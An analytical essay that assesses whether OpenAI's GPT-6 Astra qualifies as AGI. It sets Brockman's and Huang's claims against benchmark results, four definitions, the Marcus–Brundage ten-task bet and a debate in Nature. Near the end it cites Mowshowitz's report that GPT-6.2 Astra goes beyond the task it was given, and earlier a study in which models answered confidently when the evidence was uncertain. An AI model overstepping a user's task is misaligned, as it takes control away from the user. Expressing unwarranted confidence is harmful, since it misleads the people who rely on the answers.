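The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI comes mainly from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who spoke within four days of each other in September 2026. Their statements differ from each other and from what OpenAI said as a company.

### What Brockman, Huang and OpenAI said

When reporters asked Brockman on 3 September whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered "I think it might be about this model", according to Fried. The AGI Society quotes a firmer remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" as a historical claim, meaning that people may one day look back on Astra as the start of that era. Nobody can check that claim yet, and it is different from claiming that OpenAI tested Astra for AGI and it passed.

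In a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't worked out that way.

He had come closer to a definition earlier in the year. R&D World reports that he then considered himself "70 to 80% there", and expected an AGI that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI's own results for Astra don't fit that description well. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of the tasks it failed may be faulty or too hard for most people, but a system that fails more than a quarter of a computer-use test is still some way from doing almost any task that people do on a computer.

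The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which the article describes as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter actually defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition. Even if Brockman meant "smarter than humans", a testable claim must also specify which humans, the tasks, the pass mark, the reliability required and the help allowed.

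On Sunday 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI, and mentioned that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips had trained Astra. He left all five choices open. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The company didn't have to last, and Huang put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at 0%. That definition sets a task and a pass mark, but not how often the system must succeed or how much people may help. Huang didn't repeat it in September, and Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build such a company was still "a hypothetical".

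Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips, so Huang had a financial interest in the claim. This is a reason to check what he said, but it isn't evidence that he was wrong.

OpenAI itself claimed less than either man. The Next Web notes that the company's official account listed benchmark results at the launch and didn't use the term AGI. Reporting that OpenAI has declared AGI therefore presents its president's personal opinion as the company's position.

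### Which results belong to Astra

On 10 September the AGI Society, a research organisation, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The society concluded that no test is generally accepted and that Astra hasn't been tested on some of the proposed dimensions. The results it collected are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

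For two of the older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the Society's table lists only "Prior GPT evidence". A machine passes the Lovelace test if it creates something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Astra might well pass the imitation game, since GPT-4.5 did, but that result is for a different model.

The same difficulty arises with a much more impressive result. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof. Astra then helped to verify it and to formalise it, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The Society points out that abilities spread across several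 systems aren't necessarily abilities of Astra. Even if the proof is correct, Astra deserves credit only for helping to formalise and verify it.

Other models' failures are also weak evidence against Astra. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described asking GPT-5.6, an older model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to watch over it for three hours.

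### Verdicts under four definitions

| Definition | What would decide it | Evidence for Astra | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Unaided results on a random sample of paid work, weighted by wages and compared with professionals' results | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Physical work, a comparison with professionals, a record of human help | Not met |
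| Well-educated adult: matches one across all mental abilities | Scores in ten domains, including long-term memory | Strong results in mathematics and science, but no domain scores | A full set of scores, and a test of memory over several days | Undetermined |
| Efficient learner: acquires any skill a person can, as efficiently | Results on many kinds of unfamiliar task | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Tasks other than grid games, and information about its training | Undetermined |
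| Graded level: Google DeepMind's five levels | Percentiles among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Far stronger than the 2023 chatbots placed at level 1 | Percentiles for level 2 | Level 1 met, level 2 undetermined |

The economic verdict depends partly on physical work, which the charter's wording doesn't exclude. If 40% of wages go to physical work, a system without a body must outperform people at more than 83% of desk work, measured by pay, to cover half of the total (0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83). Astra's scores on computer tasks give little reason to think that it can. They don't prove that it can't, because a share of benchmark tasks isn't a share of pay, but the claim is strong and the available evidence is against it. If only desk work counts, the verdict is undetermined.

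OpenAI also reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task to reach its OSWorld score, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An employer would value the speed, but it doesn't help with the tasks Astra can't finish.

Halperin suggests an indirect check on the economic definition. If investors expected AI to raise growth sharply, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. But rates and yields reflect what investors expect, and investors could be wrong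 about Astra or expect businesses to adopt it slowly.

The claim that Astra is AGI is easiest to refute under the well-educated adult definition, out of the four. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and if Astra also scored zero, it could score at most 90% overall. Brockman would probably object to that zero. He told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system remembers by changing its parameters or by writing notes, as long as it learns and adapts to its user. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such notes as a workaround. A tester could avoid this dispute by letting Astra keep its notes, teaching it an office procedure on Monday, and checking whether it can apply the procedure on Friday.

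If AGI means an efficient learner, the ARC-AGI-3 results are the best evidence anyone has for Astra, but they cover only one family of games, and outsiders don't know how much Astra was trained on similar ones. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet.

The graded scheme's definition of AGI is the only one Astra clearly meets, at level 1, but Morris and colleagues already put ChatGPT at that level in 2023. Calling Astra AGI at level 1 is therefore true, but it doesn't show an advance over ChatGPT.

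The consultancy Forrester reached a more generous verdict with its own four-stage scale. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* places Astra at the first stage, "competent", mostly because of its results on ARC-AGI-3. To its credit, Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, a year before it had any scores to fit them to. But the first stage requires only a system that works "within a specific domain under close supervision". That sounds more like a good narrow tool than general intelligence, and Forrester's own definition of AGI includes acting autonomously across domains. Forrester also says that Astra barely passes on learning, because it loses what it learns when the session ends.

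### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They agreed that success on eight of the ten by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The list extends Marcus's earlier five tasks but leaves out cooking, because they didn't want the result to depend on robots.

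| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of code without bugs |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

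The bet's terms specify most of what Brockman and Huang left open. Developers may tailor a system to a task within reason, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. The suggested budget for each task is $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel acceptable to both Brundage and Marcus decides the result. Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if the AI falls short, and Marcus gives $2,000 if it succeeds.

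The pass mark is very high. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks, but only the six in the first two rows are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a person who could do all six would still fail. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but very few educated adults could write an Oscar-level screenplay, and Forrester is right that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence. If AGI means matching ordinary people, failing the bet would therefore be weak evidence against it, unless the system failed on the first row.

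The only counts so far, which range from zero to two of the ten tasks, are informal ones from Marcus, who is a party to the bet and expects Astra to fail. In a "VERY tentative" first reaction to Astra, quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, started by gleem, he wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. An unsigned web summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, attributes to him a count of one or two for Astra but doesn't name the tasks. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus writes that even five out of ten would surprise him. The panel hasn't had to decide yet.

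Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is relevant to the video-game task, but the ARC-AGI-3 games use simple grids and wait for the player to move. The task covers "almost any new video game", which includes many that don't use simple grids or wait for the player.

### The dispute in *Nature*

In an essay in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that AGI arrived without Astra, because current language models already qualify by the standards we apply to people. The argument has some force. We can't observe another person's general intelligence directly, so we infer it from what they say and do, and we don't withdraw that judgement when a good lawyer turns out to be bad at chemistry.

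Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the psychologist Marcus replied in the same journal and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* accuses Chen and colleagues of mistaking benchmark success for general ability. The three object in particular to treating success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI, because programs have passed versions of it by fooling inexperienced judges.

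Chen and colleagues' argument depends on the premise that good performance across many tasks supports the same conclusion about a model as it does about a person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject that premise in their reply. The reply has the better case on this point, because the evidence that abilities go together comes from people, and asking for similar evidence about models isn't a double standard.

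Part of the reply goes further and argues that behaviour can't settle the matter, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Its example is a classic experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. Nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason flexibly about other things, but we know they couldn't because pigeons fail at other tasks, and those failures are also behaviour. A different process is a reason to expect surprising failures, but finding them still requires testing.

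The reply does include one such failure. In a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their verdicts often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers even when told the evidence was uncertain. Someone who looked only at the rate of agreement would have missed this difference. The study is older than Astra, so a tester would have to repeat it on Astra to learn whether it does the same.

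The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. The reply cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that is a forecast, and a small effect could also mean that companies are slow to change how they work. The reply also cites research on which tasks AI can do, some of which dates from 2023.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that AGI had a broadly stable meaning until people with commercial motives weakened it. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already included taking a person's place in nearly any industrial or military operation, which is close to the economic definitions they criticise. They also appeal to Legg and Hutter, whose formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, regardless of how it earns them. The formula fits their demand for breadth but not their objection to judging by behaviour.

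The evidence from Astra on the disputed premise is mixed. Its results on unfamiliar games suggest that its abilities extend beyond what it was trained on, which supports Chen and colleagues, but its much lower scores on some computer work support the reply. A better test would give people and models the same familiar tasks, then change the conditions and compare how far each group's performance falls.

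### Models released since September

Several models stronger than GPT-6 Astra came out in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released three Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. GPT-6.2 Astra is a separate model, so its successes don't show what GPT-6 Astra can do. Its failures are more informative, because GPT-6 Astra would probably also fail tasks that a stronger successor fails.

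Scores relevant to the economic definition have risen. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which collects the companies' own figures, lists AutomationBench scores of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon still fail nearly half of the tasks. When Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work, both fell short of the standard for an employee. The verdict of "not met" stands for GPT-6 Astra, and these results give no reason to judge its successors differently.

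The graded level doesn't change either. Level 2 includes knowing when to ask for help. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and goes beyond the task it was given. His verdict draws on users' reactions rather than a controlled test. The model has had striking successes too. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a history professor's report that it identified the maker of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes and found a new archival source along the way.

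The biggest news was in mathematics, where Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This work is relevant to two of the ten tasks but doesn't clearly complete either. The discovery task allows little or no human involvement, but Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude. For the task of formalising proofs, Marcus and Brundage suggest testing AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with no failures allowed. Mowshowitz writes in the same post that AI models remain remarkably bad at writing, which suggests they may struggle with the book and screenplay tasks.

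The November models don't help us judge whether GPT-6 Astra meets the other two definitions. With the adapter, it already scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, so higher scores there would be little evidence of an ability to learn other kinds of skill. Judging it by the well-educated adult definition would require running the ten-domain assessment on GPT-6 Astra itself.
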